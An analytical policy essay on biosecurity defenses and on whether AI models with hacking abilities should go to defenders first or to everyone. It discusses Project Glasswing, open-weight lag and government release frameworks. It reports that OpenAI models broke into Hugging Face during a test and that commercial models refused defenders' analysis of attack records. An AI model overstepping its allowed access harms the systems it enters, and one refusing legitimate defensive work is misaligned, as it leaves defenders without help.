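In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent of suppliers screened, and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers were weak would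 choose one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information from becoming public.

### Noticing an outbreak sooner

If an attack gets past these barriers, early detection can greatly reduce the harm. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found four weeks sooner has gone through seven fewer doublings, so there are 1/128 as many infections to contain.

Ordinary tests find only the diseases they were designed to detect. A newer approach is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and look for anything unfamiliar that is spreading. Cheap sequencing helps defenders do this, and AI can help by sorting through far more data than people can. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini expect AI to improve detection and response but also to enable more sophisticated attacks (*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy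 and Programs*, 2026).

The tools only help if institutions use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. An alarm would also do little good if health officials had no plan for responding to it.

### Cleaner air and better masks

Clean air and good masks can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) examines such protection for civilians facing especially difficult biological threats.

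Suppose each person with an airborne disease infects three others on average. If cleaner indoor air cuts infections in half, and masks cut the rest by 40 percent, each person infects only 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 35 new cases, instead of almost 6 million without protection. Real results would be less impressive, because people take their masks off to eat and live with their families, and air filters do nothing against diseases that spread through food. But these measures don't have to be perfect, and they work even if nobody knows who released the disease.

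Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air. *Bioweapons*, an online research report of unclear authorship, states that a type of ultraviolet light called far-UVC can inactivate more than 95 percent of airborne germs in occupied rooms without harming people. Even if that figure is right, the lamps protect only the rooms that have them. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for reducing the spread of disease through indoor air, but building owners don't have to follow it unless local rules require it.

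Organizations may spend too little on such measures because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the benefits are spread across society. An office that cleans its air, like a car owner who buys LoJack, also protects people who pay nothing.

Masks are cheaper, but someone has to buy them before an outbreak. In March 2020 the US government had about 12 million N95 masks in its national stockpile and estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. Factories can't make up the difference in a few weeks, and during a pandemic every other country is trying to buy masks too. Reusable respirators would help, since one can last a nurse for months. A government could hand out stockpiled respirators on the first day of an outbreak, while the COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to arrive.

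## Should powerful AI go to everyone at once or to defenders first?

A stockpile of masks works because it exists before the outbreak. AI developers can give defenders a similar head start by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Such defender-first access deliberately suspends one of the four conditions, that both sides get the technology, for a limited time. It is one of four main choices for a developer with a powerful new model:

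| Choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Customers the developer accepts | Monitor users, block them or withdraw the model |
| Defenders first | Selected defenders, then everyone | The same, until the public release |
| Open weights with safeguards | Anyone | Nothing, and skilled users can remove the safeguards |
| Open weights with few safeguards | Anyone | Nothing |

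### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Keeping a model private delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A spy agency may be able to steal the weights, and a criminal gang may buy access through a middleman. A small hospital is unlikely to do either, so withholding a model can delay the hospital longer than its attackers.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when this happens. Suppose a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies and large criminal groups, find a substitute at a rate of *s* per year, and ordinary defenders at a rate of *d*. The chance of finding one doesn't depend on how long a group has been looking, so the average waits are 1/*s* and 1/*d* years. In Commey's baseline, *s* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

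Commey then adds up the time each group spends with a substitute, counting later years for less. For a group that finds substitutes at a rate of *x*, with a discount rate of *r*, the total is

*x* / (*r*(*x* + *r*))

This total rises with *x*, so withholding gives adversaries an access advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, a difference of a little over two months. These are averages, and defenders would still find a substitute first 42 percent of the time.

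Someone deciding whether to release a model may care more about who will have one by a particular date. Commey's baseline gives these figures for one year later, if everyone can use a released model immediately:

| Group | Chance of having a similar model if the developer withholds this one | Increase if the developer releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
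| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | almost 100 points |

Releasing a powerful model to everyone helps defenders more than it helps spy agencies, but it most helps opportunists, the small gangs and lone troublemakers who have no other way to get such a model. It may help small defenders less than the table suggests. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, which few hospitals have.

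The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. Suppose adversaries take six months on average to find a substitute and defenders take two years, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. A year after its release, the model would still be adding slightly more to adversaries' abilities than to defenders'.

Commey stresses that none of this shows release to be better. A full comparison also has to count misuse by opportunists, the benefits of wider access and any irreversible damage. He compared the four choices under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, defender-first access in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and open weights with few safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32 percent of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in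 8 percent with a narrower one. His waiting times are also illustrations, because nobody has measured how long each group takes to find a substitute.

### When does a head start help?

A head start is useful only if defenders finish putting protections in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of *m* per year, and the developer gives them *w* years, the chance of this is

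*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

In Commey's baseline, *m* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. They succeed 42 percent of the time with three months of exclusive access and 70 percent of the time with a year. More time can't raise the chance above 72 percent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

In Commey's less hopeful example, defenders take an average of two years to finish their work, while adversaries take three months to get a substitute. A year of exclusive access for defenders then works only 11 percent of the time, and extending it barely helps. To improve the odds, defenders would have to work faster or substitutes would have to become harder to get. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches, rather than to a date chosen in advance.

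### Project Glasswing

In 2025 policy researchers proposed that the more dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, the fewer defenders should have access to it. Developers would encourage everyone to use fairly harmless models, let vetted users such as security researchers use more capable ones, and reserve the most dangerous for very few organizations. A clinic with no security staff couldn't safely run one of the most dangerous models, but a trusted organization could use one to test the clinic's network and tell the clinic what to fix.

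Anthropic put defender-first access into practice on April 7, 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing and gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. The company said nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

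Progress was much slower where volunteers had to make the repairs. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, the results were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
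| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days developers normally get before a flaw becomes public, so it expected many more patches soon.

Anthropic widened the project in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 findings of all severities by November 2, but only 217 were marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since early September. VulnCheck also criticizes a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through it and confirmed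 six, all of low severity.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had already objected to the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing of the flaws that "almost none of them has been patched" and complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. But the public list covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The list may also miss some open-source fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes listed.

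VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442. But that rate, about one in 220, is higher than the rate for all flaws published this year, which is roughly one in 500. Two cases are too few to show that these flaws are more dangerous than usual, but they give no reason to think the flaws are less dangerous. Attackers also have less chance to exploit a flaw that defenders patch first, so a successful head start would keep the number low.

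By Commey's test, the project probably helped Mozilla a lot and many volunteers very little. Both learned about flaws early, but Mozilla had the staff to finish the work.

### How long does the head start last?

A head start ends, at the latest, when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a Claude model from February.

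Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview, which began on April 7, may last until May or June 2027. Open-weight models' usual lag of six to seven months would end that lead in October or early November, but Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. If open-weight models keep improving at their usual rate, they may need 13 or 14 months to match it. AISI warned, however, that its estimate might not hold for a leap that large. In July, American and British government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in exploiting software, and it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

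Suppose the head start lasts exactly six and a half months, and defenders finish at a steady rate, as in Commey's model. If they need a month on average, almost all finish in time. If they need five months, 73 percent do, and if they need a year, 42 percent do. The same head start can therefore be long enough for a browser company but far too short for hospitals.

When Mozilla writes a fix for Firefox, users remain vulnerable until they receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. An open-weight model can therefore be dangerous even if it is too weak to find such flaws by itself.

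A head start of several months is enough for defenders who patch quickly. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argues that open-weight models had come too close to restricted models for the restrictions to matter much. The developers of open-weight models can also choose to wait. Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi).

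Cheaper models may eventually catch up with the most expensive ones, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on whether the ability that matters has a ceiling. If a program has ten flaws, the most expensive model may find all ten first, but a cheap one will eventually find them too, and the extra spending then brings no advantage. The length of an attack that a model can carry out by itself has no obvious ceiling, so a developer that keeps increasing its spending could stay ahead. Without a ceiling, the gap closes only if ability grows extremely slowly, roughly more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A permanent gap would help rich defenders stay ahead of poor attackers, but it would also leave the most powerful models with a few rich companies and governments.

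### The case for giving everyone access

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg treats this concentration of power as the greater danger. He writes that a person with the only superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their own systems, including the "long tail" of small ones that no large company looks after. He compares this to a court, which would be unfair if only one side had a superintelligent lawyer but fairer than today if both did. He considers it most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

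The comparison with a court leaves out the judge, who makes both sides follow the same rules and decides who is right. Hackers answer to no judge, and they can choose to attack a clinic that hasn't updated its computers since last year. But Zuckerberg's point about monopoly also applies to defender-first access. During the head start, Anthropic and its partners had an unusually good tool for breaking into other people's software, and everyone else had to trust them not to misuse it.

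Zuckerberg's own proposal includes some early access for defenders. He wants developers to share unfinished versions of their models with the US government so it can start repairing critical systems while training continues. He also accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. If a model is useful two months before training ends, the government gets a two-month head start without delaying public release, though the unfinished model may miss flaws that the finished one would find.

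Meta has commercial reasons to favor openness. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that the company may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. To limit his own control, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Companies with closed models have a commercial reason to restrict access, which Commey notes protects their subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer.

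Another argument for broad access is that nobody can list in advance every defender who will need help. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the American models that are best at hacking, even though attackers may target anyone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with commercial AI models, but those models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, which also kept the records private.

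The incident shows how safeguards can hinder defenders, but Commey warns that it doesn't show that releasing more models would have prevented the attack. Companies could instead offer an emergency service to responders whose identities they have checked. Operators of critical systems could also prepare their own models in advance, without publishing them.

### When the government decides

Whoever decides which defenders get a model first has a lot of power over everyone else. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6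 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without public rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials delay a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company that made it. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, it would miss the models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

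The White House has also tried to help with repairs. On July 14 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It collects flaws found with AI, checks them, and passes them on to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws. Gold Eagle could help smaller operators without giving them a dangerous model, but they would still have to install the patches.

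### Releases that nobody can undo

According to AISI, publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Such a model may also have weak safeguards from the start. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Safeguards that experts can remove may still stop casual misuse, as Commey points out, but only if the developer builds them in.

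A developer that delays a model can still release it later, but can't take it back after release. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would do $100 million more harm than good each month for two years. Six months of testing would show whether it would, at a cost of $120 million in delayed benefits. If nobody else will publish a similar model, testing first is worthwhile because it avoids an expected $240 million of harm. If a rival will publish one in six months anyway, testing avoids only the first six months of harm, an expected $60 million, which is less than the delay costs. Waiting could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to prepare or the rival agreed to wait too.

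The calculation could be quite different in biology, and AISI warns against applying its estimate of the lag to anything except hacking. A six-month head start would have been too short to get Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine authorized, but it might be enough to improve the software that screens DNA orders. Zuckerberg would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he writes that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. By then, a new strategy could apply to the next model but not to copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.
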